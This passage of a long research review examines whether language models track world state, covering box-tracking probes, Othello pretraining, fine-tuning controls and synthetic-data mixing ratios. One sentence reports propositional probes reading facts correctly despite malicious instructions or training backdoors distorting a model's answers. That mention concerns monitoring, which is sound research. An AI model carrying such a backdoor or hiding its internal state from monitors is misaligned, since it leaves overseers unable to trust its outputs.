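| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first passage is odd enough to confuse a person, but the other two are fair tests. Predicting errors from a mechanism and then finding them is good evidence that the mechanism is real. The larger model made fewer of these errors, and almost none of the last kind, so they may be even rarer in newer models.

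The evidence against a full world state is weaker, because the models weren't very good at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, as in the probing experiments, CodeLlama listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 29% of the time. Llama did so 26–56% of the time, depending on how many operations affected the box, and 57–91% of the time with two worked examples. Repeating the global probes with those examples would show whether a model that performs well also tracks the other boxes. A linear probe can also fail because it uses the wrong labels, as the probe for black and white discs did.

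### Why prose needs less of the state than Othello

A passage about boxes gives a model much less reason to represent the whole world at every step than a game of Othello does, because the model can attend to the earlier sentences when it gets a question, and the question usually concerns one box.

Even without questions, a sentence splits an event into several tokens that each need only part of the state. Suppose the coin is in the red box, the key is in the green box, and the simulator picks one of the four possible moves at random. If each move is a single token, such as "coin from red to blue", a network has to know where both objects are to give the four legal tokens 25% each. In a sentence, the same prediction happens in steps:

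| Next word | Best possible prediction | What the network needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anna moves the … | coin 50%, key 50% | which objects exist |
| … coin from the … | red 100% | where the coin is |
| … red box to the … | blue 50%, green 50% | which box the sentence has just named |

Both versions have the same events and probabilities, but the sentence never requires both locations at once. With twenty objects, the single token would require all twenty locations at once, while the sentence would still require only one at a time.

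So the Othello result gives little reason to expect a web-trained model to represent a complete, current state after every sentence. It better supports the weaker claim that a model can work out part of the state when the next word depends on it. Under the definition used for Othello, such a model would have a world model of the box in question but perhaps not of the other boxes.

The wording can restore some of the pressure to track changes step by step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), models learned to work out the order of several objects after a series of swaps. Tang and colleagues report that those models, unlike theirs, combined the changes step by step through the layers. They suspect this is because their own text about boxes names each object that moves. Suppose instead that the key is in the red box, and Anna swaps the contents of the red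 and blue boxes, then those of the blue and green boxes. The key ends up in the green box, but neither sentence about a swap mentions it, so a model can't locate the key by finding the last sentence about it.

Researchers could test this explanation by training identical networks on the same simulated events, written as single tokens, ordinary sentences or swaps. If the need for the state causes the difference, global probes should work well on the network trained on single tokens and badly on the one trained on ordinary sentences. The three versions should have the same number of events, since sentences use more tokens.

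### Stories about tidying a room

Numbered boxes may also make the task unnatural. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The reader must then say where the coin is. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

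The researchers tested 48 people on the first four levels and language models on all five. One version of the task asked for the object's location. The other offered two continuations, and the object was taken from the right place in only one of them. People chose between the continuations, and the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to them.

People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time, with accuracy falling from 89.0% on the easiest stories to 76.0% on the hardest they saw. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were almost perfect at every difficulty level. Both are older than the study, so the task is probably too easy for current models.

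Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "coft", or with unlikely objects such as "volcano", changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually belong in a drawer. The method of testing mattered more. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their accuracy on direct questions by up to 52 points but lowered the smallest model's accuracy on continuations from 88.5% to 78.0%.

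But the stories don't require much tracking. A model could answer all eleven of the paper's example questions by finding the last sentence that names the object and giving the last place named in that sentence. In Mia's story, that is the sentence where she moves the coin to the basket. This method ignores every other object, so a model that answers these questions correctly may be working out the object's location only when asked.

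Some continuations may be even easier. In at least three of the published examples, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. For instance, a photo that went into a bag comes out of a drawer. A model could prefer the right continuation just because it repeats a word from the story.

The comparison with people also needs care, because participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a model can look back at every word. The researchers chose these limits to test ordinary reading rather than puzzle-solving. They also excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, which raises the human average.

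Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that earlier studies found tracking only in much larger models because the boxes task resembles running a program. Another possible explanation is that Drożdż and Heilbron ask where one object is, while the boxes task requires listing everything in a box. Asking what is in the basket at the end of Mia's story would help separate the effect of natural wording from that of the question.

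### Reading facts with propositional probes

Using a separate probe for each possible fact becomes impractical as the described world grows. With 50 names and 50 jobs, there are 2,500 possible facts of the form "Greg is a nurse". *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds such facts from smaller parts, which in this example would need only 100 directions, one for each name and each job.

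They first trained separate probes to recognise names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations at each token. The direction for "nurse", for example, is the average activation for texts about nurses minus the average over all jobs. If no direction matches a token well enough, the probe returns nothing. The method then links each job, country or food to a name by comparing activations within a binding subspace, a set of directions in which words that belong together, such as "Greg" and "nurse", have similar values.

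The team trained the probes on template sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored each list of facts with the Jaccard index:

*J* = facts in both lists / facts in either list.

If the text contains six facts and the probe returns six, of which five are right, *J* is 5/7, or 71%. The probes scored within 10% of the result from prompting the model, Tulu-2-13B, for the facts. This suggests the probes had detected more than the wording of the templates.

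When a malicious instruction, a backdoor planted in training or gender bias distorted the model's answers, the probes also recovered the facts more accurately than those answers did. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's internal representation of the text is wrong.

The facts in these stories never change, and Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work. Models such as Tulu process text from left to right, so the activations for "The key is in the red box" can't change when a later sentence moves the key. A propositional probe would probably return both locations. T5 avoids this problem because its encoder processes text in both directions, so probes could find a beaker's final contents in the activations for the words that first described it. In a left-to-right model, a method for reading the current state would also have to identify which facts are out of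 date.

### Templates, paraphrases and mixtures

These experiments use several kinds of text, which affect ground truth differently:

| Kind of text | What it adds | What happens to ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Words that a web-trained model can read | All four parts can stay exact |
| Paraphrases by a language model | Synonyms, pronouns and varied sentence order | State labels need checking, and the best possible prediction is hard to calculate |
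| Naturalistic stories | Characters, irrelevant details and implied events | Depends on whether templates, a model or people supply the wording |
| Notation mixed with prose | Two descriptions of one world | Exact for the notation, and as good as the wording allows for the prose |

Templates can keep everything exact only when researchers train the network themselves, because the precise effect of web training on a pretrained model's predictions is unknown. Researchers also need to record how often each template occurs. For example, if "Anna moves the key" and "The key goes" are equally common openings, an ideal observer gives each half the probability.

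Researchers can sometimes still calculate the best possible prediction when the text is paraphrased. As with hidden moves, this prediction is an average over everything that might have happened. Researchers who run the paraphrasing model themselves can get its next-word probabilities for each possible series of events, and in a small world they can compute the whole average. They can't do this if they use a company's service that hides the probabilities. Discarding bad paraphrases also changes the distribution.

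TextWorld already mixes typed commands with prose. A more revealing design would describe some simulated episodes in notation and others in sentences, then train a probe on the network's activations for the notation and test it on those for the sentences. If the probe failed, researchers should try rotating the activations, since Othello networks trained on two notations stored matching boards in different directions. Some networks should see words such as "key" in both forms and others should not, because shared tokens helped the Othello networks align their representations of the board.

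### Four costs and how to check for them

Natural-language descriptions can be ambiguous. In "Anna put the coin beside the key and then moved it", "it" could be either object. The simulator's log records which one moved, but a network that gives some probability to the other isn't wrong. Researchers should ask several readers to reconstruct the events from the text alone. Where the readers disagree, researchers can rewrite the sentence or compare the network's probabilities with a distribution over both interpretations.

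A simulator may record facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as that a drawer is locked. Researchers can find these facts by changing one in the simulator and checking whether the same text is still possible. If it is, they should label the fact "unknown" or give it a probability. The text can also leave the world's rules unstated. Suppose no box moves in any of the training stories, and in a test story Anna carries a red box with a coin inside to the kitchen. A network trained only on those training stories has no evidence that the coin moves with the box. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) describes a latent variable as "free" in a case like this, where two causal models fit the training data but give the variable different values. Researchers should score these cases separately, because a network that disagrees with the simulator may only have learned another rule that fits the data.

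The wording of a description can give away the answer. Tang and colleagues wrote "The apple is in Box 1" instead of "Box 1 contains the apple" because the question ended with "Box 1 contains the", and a model could have copied whatever followed those words earlier. Three simple baselines can catch such clues. The first guesses that nothing has changed, the second answers with the last place named with the object, and the third chooses the continuation that repeats the most words. Accuracy on the items that all three get wrong is much better evidence that a model tracks the state of the world than accuracy on the whole test.

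A language model that paraphrases template stories may leave out a move or swap two boxes, and every later label for that object may then disagree with the text. If 2% of sentences contain such an error, about 18% of ten-sentence stories contain at least one. A different model can extract the events from each paraphrase and compare them with the log, but people should also check a random sample, since two models can make the same mistake. If they find no errors in 200 sentences, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Researchers should also keep the template version of every story so that, when a probe works on the template but fails on the paraphrase, they know which sentences to check first.

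## Should a model be trained from scratch or fine-tuned after web training?

Once researchers have a simulated world described in English, they can train a new network on it or continue training (fine-tune) a model already trained on web text. A new network starts with random weights, so it shows what the synthetic data can produce alone. Fine-tuning lets researchers study how a web-trained model handles a new world. They can learn what web training had already produced only by testing the model before fine-tuning it.

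| | No synthetic training | Synthetic training |
|---|---|---|
| **Random weights** | A baseline for probes | What the synthetic data can produce |
| **Web-trained weights** | What web training has already produced | What a web-trained model does with the new world |

Comparing the two cells on the right shows how much web training helps a model learn the new world, and comparing the two in the bottom row shows what fine-tuning adds, which can be very little. In TextWorld, for example, probes read the state from T5 almost as well before fine-tuning as after it. A researcher who probed only the fine-tuned model could have credited fine-tuning with something web training had done.

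### Seven language models on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models to predict Othello moves, each with and without its earlier language training. They used the two datasets from the original Othello-GPT study, which by their count contain 132,588 championship games and about 23.8 million random games. They held out 20,000 games from each for validation and testing. The table shows how often the top prediction was an illegal move in two of their comparisons.

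| Model | 200,000 random games, not pretrained | 200,000 random games, pretrained | All championship games, not pretrained | All championship games, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 19.9% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| BART | 14.2% | 24.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| T5 | 15.7% | 32.6% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 21.2% | 45.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 16.9% | 33.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Mistral | 17.7% | 18.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
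| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 23.4% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

After training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%, with or without pretraining. Yuan and Søgaard also tested the seven models on seven other combinations of dataset and size. The pretrained version did worse in 38 of these 49 comparisons and better in 10, five of which involved Mistral. Predicting two moves in a row was harder. Even after training on all the random games, six of the seven models had a higher error rate with pretraining, usually by about one percentage point.

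So language training didn't help these models learn Othello faster, and it often seems to have slowed them down. But the comparisons don't isolate its effect very well. Yuan and Søgaard used default training settings throughout, and a learning rate that suits random weights may be a poor choice for pretrained ones. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the model fixed. If they trained all the weights in the versions without pretraining, those versions had many more trainable weights than the pretrained ones. If they used an adapter there too, most of the weights in those versions stayed random. The results are also noisy. Pretrained Flan-T5 made more errors with 200,000 random games (45.0%) than with 20,000 (25.4%), and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of this is chance.

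### What the figure of 99% measures

The paper's abstract claims "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding" for all the models. The experiment behind this claim compares networks with each other. Yuan and Søgaard gave two networks the same games, took the activations F₁ and F₂ from their last layers, and looked for a matrix W that minimises

‖WF₁ − F₂‖.

The supervised version used known pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version trained a second network to tell the converted activations from the real ones, adjusted W to make the two harder to distinguish, and then refined the match. The score is the average cosine similarity after conversion.

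The unsupervised scores in the paper's results range from 72.6% to 97.2%, so 99% isn't among them, and a cosine similarity isn't an accuracy. The score also doesn't involve the board, so two networks that had stored only the list of moves could align well too. The paper reports no baseline from untrained networks or mismatched positions, although in *MetaOthello*, a rotation brought even shuffled probe directions to a similarity of 0.68. It looks especially odd that BART and Mistral scored 97.2% on random games without any matched pairs but only 79.1% with them. This suggests that a high score may not require the right matches.

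All the aligned networks were trained from scratch on 20,000 games. On random games, networks of this kind made illegal predictions 24–38% of the time. The alignment experiment therefore provides no evidence about web training, and it is weaker evidence of a board representation than the earlier probes and interventions on Othello-GPT.

### When the new world comes as text

Othello's 60 move tokens give a model little opportunity to use its knowledge of language. Web training might help more when the model can read a description of the world. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how five text environments respond to an action. The training data for four of these came from letting GPT-4o act in them. The table gives the share of responses that a model predicted exactly.

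| Environment | Best prompted model | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

To test longer sequences, Li, Wang and colleagues had other language models carry out tasks inside the simulation, then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the same models' success rate when they acted directly in the real environment. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where it had to generate search results itself. When the simulation began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56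 to nearly 1.

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the gap in the table doesn't measure how much, because the prompted models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't the ones fine-tuned. The main results also include no network trained from random weights, so they can't show what web training contributed.

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets. A model had to predict the whole next board from the current board and everyone's orders, both given as text. Movement phases are much harder to predict than the retreats and adjustments between them because units can block or defeat each other.

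| | All phases | Movement phases | Other phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every order succeeds | 51.1% | 4.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 10.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B from random weights, 20,000 examples | 32.0% | 4.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after web training, 20,000 examples | 59.7% | 23.6% | 96.4% |

Web training nearly doubled the share of correct boards, perhaps mostly by teaching the model to read and copy text. Outside movement phases, just carrying out the orders gives the right board 98.2% of the time. The network that started from random weights was right only 59.9% of the time, so it hadn't yet learned to do even that reliably. The web-trained model could use more of its 20,000 examples to learn how orders interact. It may also have read the rules of Diplomacy, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

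More synthetic data closed much of the gap between a web-trained model and one without web training. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders and asked the models, which couldn't see the other players' orders, how the board would change. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model misses real changes or predicts false ones. After 20,000 examples, the web-trained model scored 43.9 and the model without web training scored 22.1. After 320,000, the scores were 47.1 and 44.1. On this test, web training mainly reduced the amount of synthetic data the model needed.

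Both studies use "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense. Their training data give the next state, or a description of it, as the correct answer, whereas Othello-GPT's training data never included the board. Predicting the next Diplomacy board correctly shows that a model can learn the rules, but not that it would represent a state its training text leaves out.

### Connecting a new name to old knowledge

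Fine-tuning can also answer questions that training from scratch can't. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements that each gave the distance or direction from a place with a name such as "City 50337" to a known city. No single statement was enough to identify City 50337 as Paris. One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third normally decides between them.

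The team used five real cities and about 5,000 statements for each. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised, and left out known cities less than 2,000 km away. The fine-tuned models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about its country and typical food, which the fine-tuning data never mentioned. A network trained only on the distances might learn the city's location, but it couldn't learn that the city was called Paris or what people ate there.

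Models also learned simple functions from individual input-output pairs, and could then write many of them as Python code. As a baseline, the researchers asked about a different function's codename and measured how often the model still gave the target definition. This detects whether a model tends to answer "x + 14" whatever the question. The models beat the baselines across the tasks, but Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially for complicated latent facts.

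Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later repeated the city and function tasks with the open model Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, and found a more serious failure. When they trained LoRA adapters in every layer, the model almost never showed that it had identified the hidden city or function. An adapter in a single layer worked much better, possibly because it was less prone to overfitting.

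Wang and colleagues found that this adapter added nearly the same direction to the activations regardless of the text. They then replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, which they added wherever the codename appeared, and this worked at least as well. They suggest this works because the model already represents places such as Tokyo, and the vector connects the codename to that knowledge. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same analysis to two other behaviours, including writing insecure code.

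The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the vector simply replaced the codename with the real name, it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the two names. It barely resembled that difference, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different vectors. Still, one vector can't hold a new map of the world, so the geography must have come from web training. If a probe found City 50337 in the right place after fine-tuning, that would be little evidence that the model had learned a map from the distances.

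### Improving a mechanism that already exists

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for changes inside Llama-7B after fine-tuning. Their task was a version of Kim and Schuster's boxes test in which the contents never changed. The original model was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%.

The team identified 72 attention heads in the original model that find the position of the right object in the passage and then retrieve its name. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still scored 66%. With the same 72 heads intact, the two arithmetic versions scored 73% and 72%, or 89% and 88% of their full accuracy.

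Those percentages overstate how much the original mechanism contributed to the improvement. If fine-tuning hadn't improved the 72 heads, they would still have reached 80% of the full fine-tuned model's accuracy (66/82). These heads alone produced roughly seven of the 16 points gained, and the rest required other components. Prakash and colleagues found that the corresponding mechanisms in the fine-tuned models contained 175 heads, including most of the original ones, and that the additional heads performed the same functions.

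They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original model while it read the same passage. Replacing only the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. But the evidence covers only one task and three fine-tuned models. A world with unfamiliar rules might require a new mechanism.

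### Four controls for fine-tuning studies

A study that fine-tunes a web-trained model on a synthetic world needs at least four controls:

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Train the same architecture from random weights | Crediting web training with something the synthetic data can teach alone |
| Probe the model before and after fine-tuning | Crediting fine-tuning with a representation that already existed |
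| Use invented names and rules | Mistaking memory of a familiar world for learning |
| Retest earlier abilities | Treating a damaged model as a normal web-trained one |

The network that starts from random weights should receive the same examples in the same form as the pretrained network, and have the same trainable parts. Researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each version and compare several dataset sizes, since the Diplomacy gap at 20,000 examples had nearly disappeared on one test by 320,000.

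Researchers should train one probe on the model before fine-tuning and another after, and also test the first probe on the fine-tuned model. If only the second probe works on the fine-tuned model, the model may now encode the information in different directions. The remaining baselines are probes on the random-weight network before and after it is trained from scratch. Intervening on the web-trained model before and after fine-tuning can show whether fine-tuning created a representation or only made the model use one it already had.

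Invented names alone don't ensure that a place is new to the model, since "City 50337" referred to a real city. To create a place the model can't know, researchers could put it in the middle of an ocean, as Park did when adding cities to a synthetically trained network. Changing the names and the rules separately would show which kind of earlier knowledge matters.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a web-trained model on Othello without diagonal captures. After C5 and C4, B3 and F3 are legal only under the ordinary rules. If the model assigns these squares more probability than other illegal squares, it may retain the ordinary rules from web training, or it may just favour squares near the discs. Comparing it with a network trained from random weights can help distinguish these explanations, because that network was never trained on ordinary Othello but can still learn to favour nearby squares.

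Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with altered rules. Accuracy rose by up to 60.6 percentage points on the training tasks, but it often fell on a kind of task left out of training, in one case by 25.5 points. Researchers should therefore measure prediction error on ordinary text and accuracy on related tasks, such as tracking objects in stories, before and after fine-tuning. If these get much worse, the model may no longer be a good guide to how web-trained models work. Using an adapter doesn't remove this risk. Switching it off restores the original model, but researchers run the experiment with it on.

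### What the researcher no longer knows

Fine-tuning leaves three of the four parts of ground truth intact, but researchers no longer know everything the model trained on. A web-trained model may have read Othello manuals, game records or even the test games, so its correct predictions may be memorized. Researchers know even less when they use a company's fine-tuning service. Treutlein and colleagues used OpenAI's, so they couldn't inspect the training data, the architecture or the fine-tuning method.

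Researchers can test a model for existing knowledge before they fine-tune it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cooper in which pretrained models must reconstruct a chess position from the list of moves. If a model does this well, its later success needn't come from fine-tuning. Poor answers don't prove that it has no knowledge of chess, since it may have learned the rules but fail to apply them, or represent more of the board than it can write down.

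Ni and colleagues ran a similar check on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They showed two GPT-6 models only the question, the event and the end date of each market. The models claimed to know the outcomes of 82% and 68% of the resolved markets from the test period, and about 98% of those answers were right. They claimed to know almost none of the outcomes of later markets. But the task was to predict price changes over an hour, and the models did no worse at this on the later markets, so knowing how a bet ended apparently helped them little.

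Another way to study fine-tuning is to make the first stage of training synthetic too. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) first trained networks to predict the state of a Rubik's Cube, then fine-tuned them to choose moves, and finally used reinforcement learning. With the same amount of fine-tuning, networks whose probes were more accurate gained more from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses human chess games for the first stage, synthetic reasoning about chess for fine-tuning, and puzzles for reinforcement learning.

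In experiments like these, researchers can know every training example at every stage and change the first stage to see how it affects the later ones. But a network trained only on cubes or chess has never learned ordinary language or anything else about the world, so researchers can't use it to study how such knowledge helps or hinders a model that encounters a new world.

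## What happens when a synthetic world is mixed into web text?

Researchers can also mix a simulated world into web text from the start of training. Suppose 1% of the training tokens come from simulated games of Othello and the rest from web pages. The simulator still labels every board exactly, but the network must divide its capacity between Othello and everything else, as a model trained only on web text does among its many topics.

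Researchers also keep most of the other ground truth, although they can calculate the best possible prediction only once a sequence is clearly an Othello game. They still have the whole training set, but it is too large to read, so they have to search it for web pages about Othello.

The mixing ratio, *r*, is the share of tokens that come from the synthetic source. Research on its effects has mostly used invented facts instead of games.

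### Biographies among web pages

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave each invented person a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They drew every value at random, so a network can't infer one from the others. A program wrote each fact using one of five sentence templates and shuffled the sentences every time a person's biography appeared.

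The team mixed these biographies with FineWeb-Edu or the Pile, two large text collections, and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact answer. Guessing would be right 0.44% of the time. As with Park's map of cities, the test measures whether a model has stored facts, not whether it can track a changing state.

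A typical run used 32 billion tokens. At a ratio of 0.1, it passed through 320,000 biographies about 100 times, which gives the length of each one:

(0.1 × 32 billion) / (100 × 320,000) = 100 tokens.

The table shows how much a model with 70 million parameters recalled after runs of this length, averaged over three random seeds.

| Mixing ratio | Passes through the biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
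| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

At ratios up to 0.2, the model did no better than guessing. As the ratio increased from 0.25 to 0.45, the number of passes less than doubled, but recall rose from almost nothing to more than half.

Changing the size of the model had a similar effect. At each fixed ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, recall stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped above 60% in larger ones. The jump came at a larger size when the ratio was lower. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in the mixing ratio, though Gu and colleagues could train them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, with at most 20,000 biographies.

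To test whether the low-ratio models just needed more training, the team trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

I find another of their comparisons even more convincing, because it keeps the biographies constant and changes only the amount of web text:

| Biography tokens | Web tokens | Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
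|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.8 | 87.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 0.4 | 39.7% |
| 12.8 billion | 51.2 billion | 0.2 | 0.5% |

All three models passed through the biographies about 400 times. Adding web text was enough to bring recall down to chance.

### Why a model with room to spare learns nothing

A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain this result, because the biographies should have fit in the model. Specifying one person's five facts takes about 46 bits, so specifying them for 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that trained networks store roughly two bits per parameter, which would give this model room for 140 million bits.

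They argue instead that training puts capacity where it reduces the prediction error most. Let *p* be how often a fact comes up per biography token, and let *F*(*M*) be the lowest average error on web text for a model with capacity *M*. Storing one more bit of a biography saves *rp* bits of error per training token. Spending the same capacity on web text saves (1 − *r*) times the slope of *F*. The biographies are worth storing only if

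*rp* > (1 − *r*) |*F*′(*M*)|.

Suppose *p* is 10 in a million and one more bit of capacity used for web text saves 2 millionths of a bit per web token. At a ratio of 0.1, using that bit for biographies saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 millionth of a bit per token of the mixture, while using it for web text saves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 millionths, so the model should store no biographies. At 0.2, the savings are 2 millionths for biographies and 1.6 for web text, so biographies become worth storing. The threshold is sharp because every biography is equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same ratio.

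A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so further capacity gains it less there and rarer facts become worth storing. If the error on web text follows the usual power law, *F*(*M*) = *C* + *AM*^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1).

To test this, the team made some of 10,000 biographies much more common than others and found the frequency at which recall fell below 80% in models of different sizes. This threshold decreased as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, while their fit to the web-text error predicted 1.283. The small difference compounds with size, so a model ten times as large could learn facts 14 times rarer at the measured exponent and 19 times rarer at the predicted one.

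Released models roughly follow the same pattern. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate how common a fact is, and found that larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could answer questions about less popular subjects. When they used the trend to estimate GPT-4's size, their 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters, so the law is far too imprecise to choose a mixing ratio without trying several.

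The theory also assumes that the model is fully trained and that the two sources share no information. Othello described in English would break the second assumption, because web text would also teach English grammar. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, warns that such assumptions are hard to guarantee in large training runs. The basic idea has still been useful. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on it to relate model size to the choice of training mixture.

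### Do rules have a threshold too?

Othello games might need a much smaller share of the tokens than biographies, because every game gives the model practice with the same rules, while each biography has to be memorized separately.

Gu and colleagues tested a simple rule by editing OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples that calculate

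(*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

for two random points, then mixed the collection with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on new problems again jumped at a certain model size and a certain ratio. The models hadn't memorised the answers, since there are 99 million possible problems. In a typical run at a ratio of 0.4, a model saw fewer than 3.5 million of them and got 60% of test problems right.

A second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. The 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. Always answering 99 would score 26%, so the model had learned a good part of the procedure. This task also had a threshold, but the examples made up less than 0.01% of the training tokens. A model of the same size needed biographies to be about 30% of its tokens before it recalled many of them.

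This comparison favours rules, but not conclusively, because comparing two numbers is easy and the other mathematical pages may have helped. The examples also show the largest number so far after every comparison, so they have no hidden state, unlike an Othello record.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (*Train Once, Answer All*, 2025) found that a small share of synthetic data can also be enough for harder reasoning. They replaced 0.09% of a 210-billion-token training set with synthetic school mathematics problems. This clearly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to such problems, including some that needed slightly more steps than any in training. Of the four model sizes they tested, only those with at least 546 million parameters showed this ability.

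The mixing ratio also determines how many games the network sees. An Othello game takes about 60 tokens with one token per move, or 600 if each move becomes a ten-token sentence. In a run of 32 billion tokens, that gives:

| Mixing ratio | Othello tokens | Games in notation | Games in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 million | 530,000 | 53,000 |
| 1% | 320 million | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
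| 10% | 3.2 billion | 53 million | 5.3 million |

If researchers compare notation with English at the same ratio, the network trained on English gets a tenth as many games. If that network represents the board less well, the reason may be the smaller number of games rather than the wording.

Such a difference can matter a great deal near a threshold. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model, trained at a ratio of 0.2, recalled 0.4% of the facts about 1.28 million people. Removing some of the people raised recall over the full set because each remaining person then came up more often. Recall was 1.2% with 800,000 people left and 39.8% with 720,000 left.

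### Smaller insertions of invented facts

Other researchers have inserted invented material to study how models learn and memorise facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) followed individual facts from one training step to the next. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write news articles, blog posts and other web-like documents about fictional events, with questions to test what a model had learned from them. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, and trained matching models without the insertions.

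| Study | Parameters or models | Starting point | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 14 million to 6.9 billion | Mostly random weights | 1–80% of tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | Partly trained OLMo models | Passages added once, or ten times at intervals of 100 steps |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Llama 3 and Gemma models | Finished base models | 5% of samples |
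| Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | Random weights | 0.08% or 0.016% of tokens |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 179 million to 2.7 billion | Random weights | 1.8% of tokens, across ten experiments |

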